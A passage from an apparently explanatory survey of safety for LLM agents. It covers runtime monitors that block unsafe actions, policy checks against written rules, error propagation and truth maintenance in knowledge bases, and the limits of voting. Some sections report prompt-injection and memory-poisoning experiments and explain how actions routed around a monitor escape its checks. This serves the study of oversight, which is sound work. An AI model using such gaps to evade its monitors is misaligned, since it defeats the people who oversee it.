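The 100% scores confirm that the program works, but they were almost certain in advance. The monitor read object positions and states directly from the simulator, and Yang and colleagues assumed these readings were perfect. The third row is more informative because it shows that mistranslated rules let violations through and stopped the robot from finishing its tasks.

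GPT-4 often broke rules that were in its prompt, and it did worse as the number of rules grew. On the real robot, it broke at least one rule in every run that had more than five. Newer models probably follow long lists of rules much better, but the monitor enforces the rules the same way for any model.

### Blocking, replacing and referring

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, describe a more general language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to check and the response. In this notation, the ship could have the rule:

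```
rule @fuse_needs_dead_panel
trigger pull_fuse
check !no_voltage_found
enforce stop
end
```

Besides stopping the agent, a rule can refer the action to the user or run a different action that the designer chose in advance. In a self-driving car, for example, one rule sets safe distances for following and overtaking when a vehicle is within ten metres. A rule can also have the language model reconsider, but this is the weakest response because it leaves the next choice to the model that proposed the unsafe action.

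In a test covering ten kinds of hazard, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions, depending on the hazard. It carried out none of them when a monitor checked its actions against 12 hand-written rules. The monitor took a few milliseconds to check a rule, while the robot needed about ten seconds for a task.

Rules for software were less precise. Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions, and by a count of their results, the rules flagged 333 of the programs it tried to run. The researchers inspected these and judged 58 to be harmless. Referring an action to a person makes sense for rules like these, because a program cannot easily determine whether a script that reads from a website will do damage.

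OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from 2024, wrote rules that stopped 87% of the risky code in a separate test, but some of its other rules missed their purpose. Given a vague guideline about avoiding unsafe results when pouring liquids, it wrote a rule that banned all pouring, even to water a houseplant. For a law that limits cars to 30 km/h in fog or rain, it wrote a rule that applied only in the fast lane, and the monitor enforced both rules as written.

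### Checking answers against a written policy

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a related product called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, a customer uploads a policy document, and language models turn it into formal rules and variables, which people can review and test. At run time, several language models translate each question and answer into premises and claims, and a solver checks these against the rules.

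Suppose the policy grants parental leave to full-time employees with more than 12 months of service. An employee writes that they work full time and have been there for 18 months, and the chatbot replies that they can take leave. The premises are `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and the claim is `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. The claim follows from the premises and the rule, so the verdict is VALID. The verdict would be INVALID if the claim contradicted them, and SATISFIABLE if the claim could be either true or false. If too few translations agree, the product reports that the text is ambiguous.

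According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the product only returns findings and does not block anything itself. To use it as a monitor, the customer must add code that withholds every answer without a VALID verdict.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", without defining accuracy. The likely source of the figure is a measure called soundness, which Amazon's researchers define in a paper on the product, An, Bayless and colleagues' *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*:

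soundness = 1 − (wrong answers approved ÷ all decisions)

They tested the product on 563 questions and answers, three times each, using rules that nobody had reviewed:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Soundness | 99.4% |
| Wrong answers approved | 10 of 558 (1.8%) |
| Correct answers approved | 169 of 1,131 (14.9%) |
| Approvals that were mistaken | 10 of 179 (5.6%) |
| Decisions that were right, approvals and refusals together | 42.4% |

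The advertised wording suggests that the product recognises nearly all correct answers, but in this test it approved only about one in seven. Soundness in this sense is also easy to score well on. A check that approved nothing would score 100%, and a check that approved everything would score 99% if the chatbot was wrong only once in a hundred answers. (The word has a different meaning here from its meaning for reasoners and verifiers, which allows no exceptions.)

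Even so, the product was more cautious than using language models to judge the answers. A vote of three such judges approved 30 wrong answers, three times as many as the product did, but also more than twice as many correct ones. Human review of the rules also seems to help. In a test of only 62 cases on one airline's refund policy, it raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong answers approved from 2 to 0.

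A VALID verdict covers only what the variables capture. In an AWS example, a student uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The check may approve the claim if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. Similarly, the check on parental leave takes the 18 months of service from the employee's own message and does not compare that figure with the payroll.

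### What the guarantee depends on

A monitor's guarantee is easy to prove. The automaton does not start in the Broken state, and the monitor never allows an action that would lead there, so no run of allowed actions breaks the rule. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, also proved in Lean that their monitor's decisions match the meaning of its temporal rules. They note that the proof assumes the rules are right, every action that matters passes through the monitor, and the monitor's information about the world is accurate.

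The rule for panel 3 fails the first of these conditions. Once the panel has passed a test, the automaton stays in Cleared forever. If somebody restored the power a week later, the monitor would still allow a technician to pull the fuse. Let `restore` mean that power returns to the panel, and let R stand for the earlier formula. The corrected rule is

R ∧ G (restore → R)

and its automaton goes from Cleared back to Waiting whenever the power returns. LEANGUARD's rules look backwards in time, which makes this simpler to write: a technician may pull the fuse only if the power has stayed off since a test. No proof about the monitor would have revealed the mistake, because the monitor enforced the first formula perfectly. Faults in translating rules from English cause the same trouble.

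Meeting the second condition requires control over every route to the action. If the agent can tell the technician to go ahead in a chat message, a monitor that checks only work orders will miss it. Sankar and colleagues measured this problem in tests where attackers planted instructions for the agent. Attacks whose harm lay in the text of a reply succeeded in 30% of customer-service and travel cases with the monitor and 41% without it. General-purpose commands are also a problem because one command can have almost any effect. LEANGUARD blocks such commands when it cannot determine what they would do.

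A monitor cannot prevent some events, such as a crew member restoring power with a hand switch. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) draws on older work that separates actions a monitor can control from those it can only observe. A sensor on the switch would at least let the monitor return to Waiting and block the next attempt to pull the fuse.

### Evidence that does not share the error

The third condition matters most for the panel 3 accident. Suppose the ship's monitor enforces this rule:

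G (pull → de_energised)

In words, whenever a technician pulls the fuse, the panel must be de-energised. At two o'clock the agent orders a technician to pull it. The knowledge base still contains `de_energised(panel3)`, which the language model wrote after misreading the log, and the panel is still live. Whether the monitor prevents the accident depends on where it gets the value of `de_energised`:

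| | Monitor that reads the knowledge base | Monitor that requires a fresh voltage reading |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | `de_energised(panel3)`, from the log entry about noon | a meter connected to panel 3 at two o'clock |
| What the evidence indicates | the panel is off | the panel is live |
| Verdict on the order | allowed | blocked |

Even if the first monitor has a correct rule and a proof that it enforces the rule, it still approves the order, because it relies on the same false statement as the reasoner. OntoAgent's precondition check has the same weakness, since it compares preconditions with the agent's own model of the situation.

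A check can catch an error only if its evidence is independent of that error. Suppose that one in a hundred knowledge-base entries listing a panel as de-energised is false, and that a voltage test misses a live panel once in a thousand times. If the two mistakes have unrelated causes, about one entry in 100,000 will be false and still pass the test. If the check rereads the knowledge base instead, every false entry passes, and the rate stays at one in a hundred. Adding more programs that read the same entry would not reduce it.

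Using a separate program or a different language model is therefore not enough. If two models read "Panel 3 was due to be de-energised at noon", both may wrongly conclude that the panel is de-energised, even if different companies built them. A meter doesn't help either if the language model types the reading into the knowledge base. *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) describes a system that addresses this by making every verified claim depend on a tool's recorded output, whichever model proposed it. A model can still attach a genuine reading to the wrong claim, for example by using panel 5's voltage to support a claim about panel 3.

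LEANGUARD takes facts about a customer's order from the shop's database and ignores claims about them in the language model's output or in retrieved documents. The monitor would therefore ignore a planted note that the customer had already approved a payment. However, in the customer-service tests, a separate language model produced the customer's confirmations, partly from the conversation. Sankar and colleagues examined cases that a judge had flagged and found that some of these confirmations were wrong.

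Evidence can also go out of date. *Agents as Software* (2026) recommends recording where each fact came from, when it was observed, and whether later events have invalidated it. Existing tests for agents rarely include this information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) found that the recorded runs in two collections mostly lacked approvals, times and state changes, so general temporal rules gave the same results as a simple keyword filter would have.

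Missing evidence should never count in favour of an action. LEANGUARD blocks any action if the data for a relevant rule are missing or malformed, and the ship's monitor should do the same when the meter returns no reading.

Even a correct, fresh reading covers only one of the conditions for safe work. The monitor also needs separate evidence that the switch is locked, such as a sensor on the switch or a check by a second technician who has not read the log.

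### What strict rules cost

An obvious objection is that strict rules stop useful work. The measured cost ranges from a few percentage points to most of what an agent could do:

| Monitor and tasks | Completed without the monitor | Completed with it |
|---|---|---|
| AgentSpec, safe household tasks | 58.6% | 54.3% |
| LEANGUARD, customer service, bare refusal | 72.7% | 68.9% |
| LEANGUARD, customer service, refusal with a reason and a hint | 72.7% | 70.9% |
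| LEANGUARD, permission to read but not to change anything | 53.1% | 12.5% |

The last row supports the objection, but most of that loss came from withholding permissions that the tasks needed. An agent with too few permissions is very safe but does little work. In the telecom part of the same test, where ordinary tasks rarely involved changing anything, completion stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55% to 2%. The customer-service results better show how much well-fitted rules reduce task completion, and the reduction there was not statistically significant when the agent received a reason for each refusal.

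Agents rarely recovered from refusals. They later met the missing requirement and carried out 5.5% of the refused actions when the monitor gave no reason, and 9.1% when it gave one. Many of the other refused actions should never have gone ahead, so a rate near 100% would be a bad sign. But some needed only a small correction. Sankar and colleagues took 252 actions that the monitor had refused because of a wrong value and searched for a permitted variant of each. They found one for 88, typically in two milliseconds. Most of these variants sent a refund to the original payment method. The search ran only on recorded refusals, so its effect on task completion is unknown.

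For pulling a fuse, even a loss of several percentage points would be well worth it, because a refused order usually means the crew waits for another test. Other actions are harder, since a monitor that only blocks actions can't prevent harm caused by inaction. In one of Wang and colleagues' driving scenarios, the car broke a traffic law by stopping in the fast lane behind an obstacle. Restoring power to a fire pump poses a similar problem. If the sensor on the pump's switch fails during a fire, the monitor should immediately refer the order to the officer in charge, because somebody may be working on the circuit but the crew may need the water.

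## How one false statement spreads and how it is withdrawn

A monitor with a voltage meter would block the order to pull the fuse in panel 3, but `de_energised(panel3)` would stay in the knowledge base, and the agent would keep using it for every other decision about that panel. Somebody has to remove the false statement and whatever the agent has concluded from it. Removing those conclusions depends on provenance, the record of where each statement came from and which conclusions rely on it.

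### Four paths from a false premise to behaviour

A false statement spreads fastest through the conclusions derived from it. Forward chaining turned the misread log entry into `safe_to_work_on(panel3)` and then into `may_pull_fuse(panel3)`. One bad decision can also lead to more, as when robots in the HARMONIC experiment chose the wrong command and then repeated the same actions in a loop. Conclusions derived by a reasoner are easy to trace because the program can record which premises each step used.

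An error lasts longer if the agent turns it into a rule. Suppose the maintenance agent has the language model generalise from the job on panel 3, and stores the result:

```
de_energised(X)  ←  shutdown_planned(X, T) ∧ past(T)
```

Under this rule, every panel counts as de-energised once its planned shutdown time has passed, so a mistake about one panel now affects the whole ship. *STAR* (Sakib and Sun, 2025), which is unrelated to STARS, describes a robot cook that stores plans in a similar way. A language model writes a plan for a new dish, and if the robot carries it out successfully, the plan goes into a knowledge graph for reuse. GPT-4 Vision checks about ten camera frames per short task for failures, so a failure it misses could leave a bad plan in the graph.

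Stored knowledge also changes which questions the agent asks. STAR searches its graph first and queries the language model only if it finds no exact match. This saves calls, but it also means that nothing prompts a second look at a stored plan. On the ship, the consequences could be worse. Suppose the agent orders voltage tests by this rule:

```
needs_voltage_test(X)  ←  holds_blown_fuse(X) ∧ not de_energised(X)
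```

Here "not" means that the agent has no grounds for believing the statement. Because the agent believes the false fact, it does not order the one test that would have shown that the fact was false.

Finally, the agent can read its own output as evidence. Suppose it writes "Panel 3 de-energised, fuse removal ordered" in the ship's log. On the next watch, the language model reads the entry and proposes `de_energised(panel3)` again. This time the entry supports the fact, so even a perfect source check would accept it. The fact now seems to have two sources, although both come from one misreading.

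Agents that learn from examples have the same problem. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) found that agents tend to imitate their stored records of past tasks. A driving agent that saved its own imperfect routes did worse from the start than a version whose records contained the correct routes.

### Following an error through an agent's memory

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, planted single errors in conversations and measured how long they lasted. They built 144 conversations of 15 turns each, about matters such as a user's plans and preferences. At turn 3, they replaced the assistant's reply with either a correct version or one that differed only in a single false statement. They then ran each conversation in four ways:

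- with the correct reply throughout;
- with the false reply going only into the assistant's memory;
- with the false reply going only to the simulated user, whose next question might then build on it;
- with the false reply going to both.

When both the memory and the user received the false reply, the error appeared in the next reply 58 percentage points more often than in the clean version for one model and 64 points more often for another. Twelve turns after the error, the differences had fallen to 4 and 7 points. But the error was more persistent than the assistant's ordinary replies suggested, because it often remained in memory after it had disappeared from the conversation, and the assistant could still repeat it when asked directly. The error's effects lasted longer when it spread through memory than when it spread through the user's questions.

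How long the error lasted also depended on the type of memory. It gradually faded when the assistant rewrote a running summary after every turn, but remained when the assistant stored each exchange as a separate entry. A knowledge base resembles the second type, since its facts do not fade with disuse.

The study used small models with 7 billion parameters, and the researchers kept only conversations in which the false reply had put the error into memory. It therefore shows how errors persist once stored, but doesn't estimate how often a current model would store one.

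*MemDoctor* (2026) traced errors planted in the memory of an agent that stores text and images. Distorting a stored value raised the share of wrong answers by 43 percentage points, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the distorted record. Citing memory therefore gave no protection against these errors, because the agent accurately cited a record that was itself wrong.

### How often an answer rests on a falsehood

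Suppose 2% of the facts in a knowledge base are false, and the errors are independent. An answer is exposed if at least one of the facts it rests on is false. For an answer that rests on n facts, the probability of this is

1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ

For four facts, this is 7.8%. By the same formula, a store of 50 facts has a 64% chance of containing at least one falsehood.

If 20 of 1,000 proposed facts are false, a check that catches 80% of falsehoods and rejects no truths will catch 16 of them. That leaves 4 false facts among 984, or about 0.41%.

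| | No check | Check that catches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| False facts in the knowledge base | 2% | 0.41% |
| An answer that rests on four facts is exposed | 7.8% | 1.6% |
| A store of 50 facts contains a falsehood | 64% | 18% |

Real checks are weaker. At the rates Hobbs and Hinson measured for fast source checkers, the last two figures would be about 3% and 31%, and the agent would also lose about 11% of its true facts.

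Independence is a doubtful assumption, because a model that misreads "was due to be" once will probably misread it in other entries. The union bound avoids the assumption. If pᵢ is the probability that fact i is false, then

P(at least one of the facts is false) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

This holds because the sum counts every case with a false fact at least once, and more than once if several facts are false. For four facts at 2% each, the bound is 8%, though the true figure could be as low as 2% if the four facts are always wrong together. For 50 facts, the bound is 100%, which is correct but useless. With the 80% check, the bound for 50 facts falls to about 20%.

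An average error rate can also understate how often the facts that lead to action are false. Suppose the ship has 100 panels, of which 5 are de-energised, and the language model gets the state of each panel wrong 2% of the time. On average, it will list 4.9 panels as de-energised correctly and 1.9 wrongly. This means that 28% of the entries that would let a technician reach into a panel are false, compared with 2% of all entries.

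An agent exposed to a false statement may still act correctly, because the answer has other support or the false fact makes no practical difference. In the *MemDoctor* experiment, distorting a record raised the failure rate by 68 points when that record was the only evidence, but by 10 points when other records or images still supported the right answer. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) planted false information in agents' memories before a multiple-choice test, and only 82 of 1,064 answers changed. The weakest model changed up to 34% of its answers in one subject, whereas GPT-5.4-Mini never changed more than 1%.

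A language model can ignore a false memory if its other knowledge contradicts it, but a reasoner that follows fixed rules will use a false fact every time a rule calls for it. On panel 3, `may_pull_fuse` can be derived in only one way, which requires every premise. If the stored fact `holds_blown_fuse` is false, the technician wastes a trip, but if `de_energised` is false, the order to pull the fuse is dangerous because the power is still on.

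### When the knowledge base contradicts itself

Suppose a technician's meter now supplies `live(panel3)`, and the ontology contains the constraint that nothing is both live and de-energised. The knowledge base contradicts itself, and in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. To see why, let A be "panel 3 is de-energised" and let B be any statement at all, such as "panel 7 is safe to work on":

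1. A is true, so "A or B" is true.
2. But A is also false, so B must be the part of "A or B" that is true.

The definition of entailment gives the same result. No interpretation makes every statement in a contradictory knowledge base true, so none makes them all true while making B false.

Practical agents rarely derive arbitrary conclusions from a contradiction, because a forward-chaining reasoner adds only what its rules conclude, and nobody writes a rule that leads from a contradiction to panel 7. This makes the reasoner incomplete with respect to classical logic, which is an advantage here. The remaining danger is that the agent keeps both contradictory facts and uses whichever one a rule mentions. It could order the fuse removal based on one fact and warn the crew about the panel based on the other.

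A designer can prevent this by having the constraint raise an alarm and suspend any action that depends on either fact. de Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, argues that only the statements a contradiction directly affects need to be removed and the rest remain useful. In practice, it is hard to find out which statements a contradiction affects.

### Truth maintenance

*A Truth Maintenance System* (Doyle, 1979) describes a system that records the reasons for each of a program's beliefs so that it can find which ones to withdraw. The system keeps a node for every statement and marks it "in" if the program currently believes it and "out" otherwise. A statement that is out is not necessarily false, because the program may just have no reason to believe it. Each node has one or more justifications, each listing statements that must be in and, optionally, statements that must be out.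 A node is in if at least one of its justifications holds.

The optional list makes it possible to believe something until a reason appears not to. The ship's agent could accept a fact from log entry 12 unless `misread(entry12)` is in. To withdraw the fact, an officer adds a reason for believing that the model misread the entry, and the system updates the rest:

| Statement | Justification | Before | After |
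|---|---|---|---|
| `misread(entry12)` | the officer's correction | out | **in** |
| `de_energised(panel3)` | the model's reading of entry 12, unless `misread(entry12)` | in | **out** |
| `open(panel3)` | door sensor | in | in |
| `holds_blown_fuse(panel3)` | technician's report | in | in |
| `safe_to_work_on(panel3)` | `de_energised(panel3)` and `open(panel3)` | in | **out** |
| `may_pull_fuse(panel3)` | `safe_to_work_on(panel3)` and `holds_blown_fuse(panel3)` | in | **out** |
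| `needs_voltage_test(panel3)` | `holds_blown_fuse(panel3)`, unless `de_energised(panel3)` | out | **in** |

Withdrawing the false fact also removes the two conclusions that depended on it and restores the voltage test it had suppressed. The two facts from other sources remain.

If `de_energised(panel3)` had a second, independent justification, such as a meter reading, it would rightly stay in. But statements must not stay in only because they support each other. Suppose the knowledge base also has the rules that a de-energised panel is isolated and that an isolated panel is de-energised. After the withdrawal, each statement could still justify the other. Doyle's system prevents this by requiring every belief to have support that does not depend on the belief itself.

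This requirement works only if the agent records the whole chain. If the second justification is the agent's own entry in the ship's log, the support is also circular, but the circle passes through a document outside the knowledge base. To detect the circle, the agent has to record that it wrote the entry and which facts it based the entry on.

De Kleer's version of truth maintenance labels each statement with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. Let L be the assumption that the model read the log correctly, D that the door sensor works, and T that the technician's report is right:

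| Statement | Label |
|---|---|
| `de_energised(panel3)` | {L} |
| `open(panel3)` | {D} |
| `holds_blown_fuse(panel3)` | {T} |
| `safe_to_work_on(panel3)` | {L, D} |
| `may_pull_fuse(panel3)` | {L, D, T} |

A statement holds under a set of assumptions if that set contains at least one of the sets in the statement's label. Withdrawing the log reading requires no recalculation. The agent leaves out L, and the remaining set {D, T} does not contain {L, D, T}, so `may_pull_fuse(panel3)` no longer holds. If a meter reading, M, contradicts the log reading, the system records {L, M} as a "nogood", a set of assumptions that cannot all be true, and removes from the labels any set that contains it. The agent can still work out what would follow from either reading alone.

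These labels would be especially useful in an agent that contains a language model. Before a dangerous action, a program could leave out every assumption that came from the model and check whether the remaining assumptions still support the action. The order for panel 3 would fail this check.

The disadvantage is that the labels can become large. There are up to 2ⁿ combinations of n assumptions, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 assumptions, although the system does not list them all. De Kleer recommends the method for tasks that involve comparing many possible solutions. Doyle's version is probably enough for an agent that mostly needs one current picture of the ship, with assumption labels reserved for the premises of dangerous actions.

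### Deciding what to give up

Once the agent knows which statement is wrong, truth maintenance finds the others that must be withdrawn, but often the agent does not know which one is wrong. Suppose an electrician reports only that panel 3 is not safe to work on. The agent had derived that the panel is safe from two facts and a rule, so it has to give up at least one of the three. Belief revision is the branch of logic that studies how to choose.

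The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) describes the standard theory, known as AGM after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who published it in 1985. To remove a statement, the agent first lists the largest parts of its knowledge base that do not imply it. For `safe_to_work_on(panel3)`, there are three:

- `open(panel3)` and the rule;
- `de_energised(panel3)` and the rule;
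- `de_energised(panel3)` and `open(panel3)`.

The agent then selects the best of these and keeps whatever the selected ones have in common. If it selects only the first, it loses just the language model's fact. If it cannot choose and selects all three, it loses everything, because no statement appears in all of them.

The choice therefore depends on how the agent ranks its statements. Gärdenfors proposed giving up the beliefs with the least explanatory power, which usually means keeping general rules and dropping single facts. That is sensible if experts wrote the rules, but if a language model drafted them, the agent could keep a wrong rule and discard a correct sensor reading. Ranking statements by their source would be safer.

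AGM defines revision, in which new information may conflict with old, as removal followed by addition. If K is what the agent believes and p is the new statement, then

K ∗ p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

The agent first removes the belief that p is false, along with enough of the beliefs that support it, and then adds p. The Success postulate requires the agent always to end up believing p. The encyclopedia calls it the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision, and it is a particularly bad policy for input from a language model. Suppose a technician has tested panel 3 and found it live. An hour later, the model rereads the old entry about the planned shutdown and proposes `de_energised(panel3)`. Success requires the agent to accept this and drop the test result, and every further call to the model could overturn a measurement in the same way.

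Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility limited revision*, studied forms of revision that can refuse new information. In the basic version, the designer specifies a set C of credible statements. If p is in C, the agent revises as usual. If not, its beliefs stay as they were:

K ? p = K ∗ p if p is in C, and K otherwise

This would protect the technician's result, but the designer needs a separate set C for each source. C is a set of statements, and `de_energised(panel3)` is the same statement whether it comes from a meter or a language model. With separate sets, the agent can accept statements about voltage from a meter and reject them from the model.

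A related method, screened revision, accepts any new statement that is consistent with a protected core of beliefs. It would also protect the test result if the result were in the core. But it would have accepted the original false statement about panel 3, because nothing in the knowledge base contradicted it.

*Two level credibility-limited revisions* (Garapa, 2020) adds a middle level for information that is only partly credible. The agent stops believing the opposite of the new statement but does not accept the statement itself. This suits a language model's warnings well. If the model outputs a warning that somebody may have restored power to panel 3, the agent would stop treating the panel as de-energised without recording that it is live. The fuse order would then lose its support. If the warning was wrong, the result would be one more voltage test.

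### Agents that revise what they have stored

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe a truth maintenance system for memories written in ordinary language. When new evidence arrives, a language model classifies how it relates to each stored memory. A program then follows the recorded dependencies and marks each affected memory as superseded, in need of verification, or of historical interest only. *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026), a joint statement from a summit on AI data, holds that nobody has yet connected belief revision to language-model agents, but with this system that is no longer quite true.

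PACMI made 3 errors on 300 test questions, compared with 29 for the best rival. Nearly all of that advantage came from questions based on an outdated fact, which PACMI detects and corrects before it answers. Tracing the consequences of a change contributed less. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors, a difference that was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Each test case had only six memories, so the model usually saw the new evidence anyway. The researchers also supplied the dependencies, and finding these in ordinary text is probably the hardest part.

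The experiment gives clearer support for keeping old statements than for tracing dependencies. A system that rewrote its memories in place got 58 of 100 questions about the past wrong because it had overwritten the answers. On the ship, an investigator would need to know which statements the agent held as true at two o'clock, even after an officer had corrected them. The agent should distinguish a statement that was never true from one that has stopped being true. If the power was off at noon and came back at one, the agent should add an end time to the statement instead of marking it as a misreading.

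*A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* (Kim, Islam and Goel, 2026) goes further and gives an agent a model of how it works. The agent, SAMI, suggests fellow students to meet on a large online master's programme at Georgia Tech. ChatGPT extracts students' locations, hobbies and courses from their introductory posts into a knowledge graph, and a program looks for matches. Over ten semesters and more than 11,000 users, students often asked for corrections. SAMI might list a student as living in Atlanta who had never mentioned the city, or mistake a former home for a current one.

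The self-model describes SAMI's tasks, the methods that carry them out and the knowledge they use. When a student writes "I don't live in New York", the agent proceeds as follows:

1. It extracts the details in question and compares the message with the description of each task, to find the task that probably went wrong. If no task is similar enough, it stops.
2. It retrieves the student's stored data and original post. ChatGPT then classifies the problem as an invention, an omission, a misinterpretation or a change in the student's life.
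3. It looks up the repair function for that task in a library written in advance, and updates the student's record.
4. It explains to the student what it changed and why.

In a test with 20 cases based on real student data, the agent found the right task and type of error in 15, made the right change in 18 and gave a correct explanation in all 20. It got all three right in 15 cases. Most of its mistakes came from very short messages, such as "It's ML for Trading", and it made none in a preliminary test with longer messages. The results are encouraging, but the researchers inserted the errors themselves and tested only five cases of each type.

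The design works partly because students reliably know where they live, so SAMI can safely accept nearly every correction. A ship's agent could not as safely accept corrections to voltages from every crew member. The repair changes the stored data but not the extraction method, so ChatGPT could make the same kind of mistake with the next post.

### What cannot be withdrawn

Retraction works only on statements whose dependencies the agent has recorded. Li and colleagues guarantee that erasing a source removes the saved conclusions that depend on it, but only if those conclusions have a certificate. Retracting a source therefore leaves in place any rule learned from it without recorded provenance. Suppose the officer corrects the reading of entry 12, but the agent still has the rule it learned from that job, that a panel is de-energised once its planned shutdown time has passed. The log records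 a planned shutdown for panel 3 at noon, and it is now after two. The reasoner therefore derives `de_energised(panel3)` again in the next round, this time from a true fact and a false rule.

Doyle's system can also give nodes and justifications to rules, which would let the agent withdraw a rule along with the episode that produced it. But this works only if the link between them is recorded when the agent learns the rule. The link is easy to leave out in systems that learn from a single example, as the STARS robot does, because the rule works just as well without it. If the link is missing, the safest course is to suspend, pending review, every rule the agent learned after the false fact entered the knowledge base, although this will also suspend some good rules.

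Actions are even harder to reverse. If the technician has not started, the agent can cancel the work order, provided it recorded that the order depends on `may_pull_fuse(panel3)`. If the technician has already pulled the fuse, the crew can replace it but can't undo an electric shock.

Messages fall somewhere in between. Xiao and colleagues repaired some of their conversations a few turns after the error. Correcting only the assistant's memory removed 70% of the remaining effect, correcting only the conversation removed 28%, and correcting both removed 98%. The researchers could replace the conversation with a clean copy, but on the ship, people have already read the agent's messages and may have planned their work around them. The agent would have to send a correction to everyone who received the original order, which it can do only if it kept a list of them.

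## Bounding errors by agreement, abstention and calibration

An agent can withdraw a false statement only after somebody notices it. A designer who cannot tell which of an agent's statements are false can still try to limit how many there are, for example by letting the agent answer only when repeated calls agree. Such methods give statistical guarantees, whereas a validator or a monitor gives a logical one.

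A logical guarantee covers every output. For example, no plan that a sound validator accepts breaks a precondition in the domain model, however many plans the agent makes. A statistical guarantee limits the share of outputs that are wrong. It might limit errors to 5% of the agent's readings of the log, provided that new entries resemble the ones used for testing, but it can't establish whether today's reading of panel 3 is correct. Statistical guarantees can, however, apply where nobody knows how to write a sound check, such as when checking whether a reading is faithful to the entry.

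### What abstention costs

Suppose an agent faces N cases, gets C right and W wrong, and abstains on the rest. Three figures describe the result:

- **Coverage** is the share of cases it answers, (C + W) / N.
- **Answered accuracy** is the share of its answers that are right, C / (C + W).
- **Accuracy over all cases** is C / N, which counts every abstention as a failure. It equals the other two multiplied together.

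CPUNeSy's medical test, described earlier, shows the trade-off. For Seed, Li and colleagues report these results on 1,100 questions, with one extraction of the patient's data and with two that had to agree:

| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Coverage | Answered accuracy | Accuracy over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One extraction | 866 | 103 | 131 | 88.1% | 89.4% | 78.7% |
| Two that agree | 797 | 61 | 242 | 78.0% | 92.9% | 72.5% |

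The stricter policy withheld another 111 answers, 42 wrong and 69 right. Requiring a second call to agree with the first can never raise accuracy over all cases, because it only removes answers. It can raise accuracy on the cases answered, but so can answering only the easiest questions, so that figure means little unless coverage (the share of cases answered) is reported with it.

### Why agreement misses some errors

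Some errors are independent and vary from call to call, as when a model skips a line of the log once, while others are shared across calls because the model misunderstands the entry the same way every time.

Suppose the ship's agent asks a language model twice whether a log entry reports that a panel has passed its voltage test. On 6% of entries, both calls make the same mistake. On the other 94%, each call independently has a 5% chance of error.

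| Outcome | One call | Two calls that must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong through a shared error | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Wrong through slips | 4.7% | 0.2% |
| Wrong in total | 10.7% | 6.2% |
| Unanswered | 0% | 8.9% |
| Right | 89.3% | 84.8% |

Requiring two calls to agree removes nearly all the slips but none of the shared errors. If all mistakes were independent, a 10.7% error rate for one call would mean that two calls agree on a wrong answer in 1.1% of cases, less than a fifth of the true figure. Disagreements are visible while the agent runs, but to measure shared errors, somebody has to establish the right answers for a sample of entries and count how often both calls are wrong.

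Shared errors are common. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) reports that a majority vote over three Gemini calls scored 77.4% on questions about videos, compared with 78.5% for a single call. The vote scored lower because two or three of the calls often misread the video in the same way, such as by counting one object twice when it appeared in two shots.

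Using several different models helps less than one might hope. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on questions about Colombian law and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but a majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

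Reasoning may make agreement between answers weaker evidence that they are correct. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared the same models with reasoning on and off, using about 75,000 samples. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. The harm to voting was modest, since reasoning also left fewer questions on which a vote could change the result.

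*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a rough way to discount repeated calls. If ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two calls, then N calls are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.3, eight calls are worth 2.6, and no number of calls is worth more than 1/ρ, or 3.3. In the log example ρ is about 0.53, so even a thousand calls would be worth less than two. An obvious remedy is to give each call a different problem-solving strategy, but this did not work on the competition mathematics problems in that study.

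### CPUNeSy's bound on voting

Li and colleagues prove a limit on what voting can achieve. Let β be the share of queries with a shared error. On those queries, each call independently gives the same wrong answer with a probability of at least 1 − σ, where σ is below ½. On all other queries, each call is independently right with a probability of at least ½ + δ, where δ is above 0. The system makes k calls, answers if more than half of them agree, and otherwise abstains. Its probability of giving a wrong answer, err(k), then satisfies

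β · [1 − exp(−2k(½ − σ)²)] ≤ err(k) ≤ β + exp(−2kδ²)

where exp(x) means e to the power x. In words, as the number of calls grows, slips stop mattering and the error rate settles at β, the share of queries with a shared error.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of many independent trials falls far from its expected value. On an ordinary query, the right answer can fail to win a majority only if the share of right calls falls at least δ below its expected value, which happens with probability at most exp(−2kδ²). On a query with a shared error, the same argument shows that the wrong answer is very likely to win.

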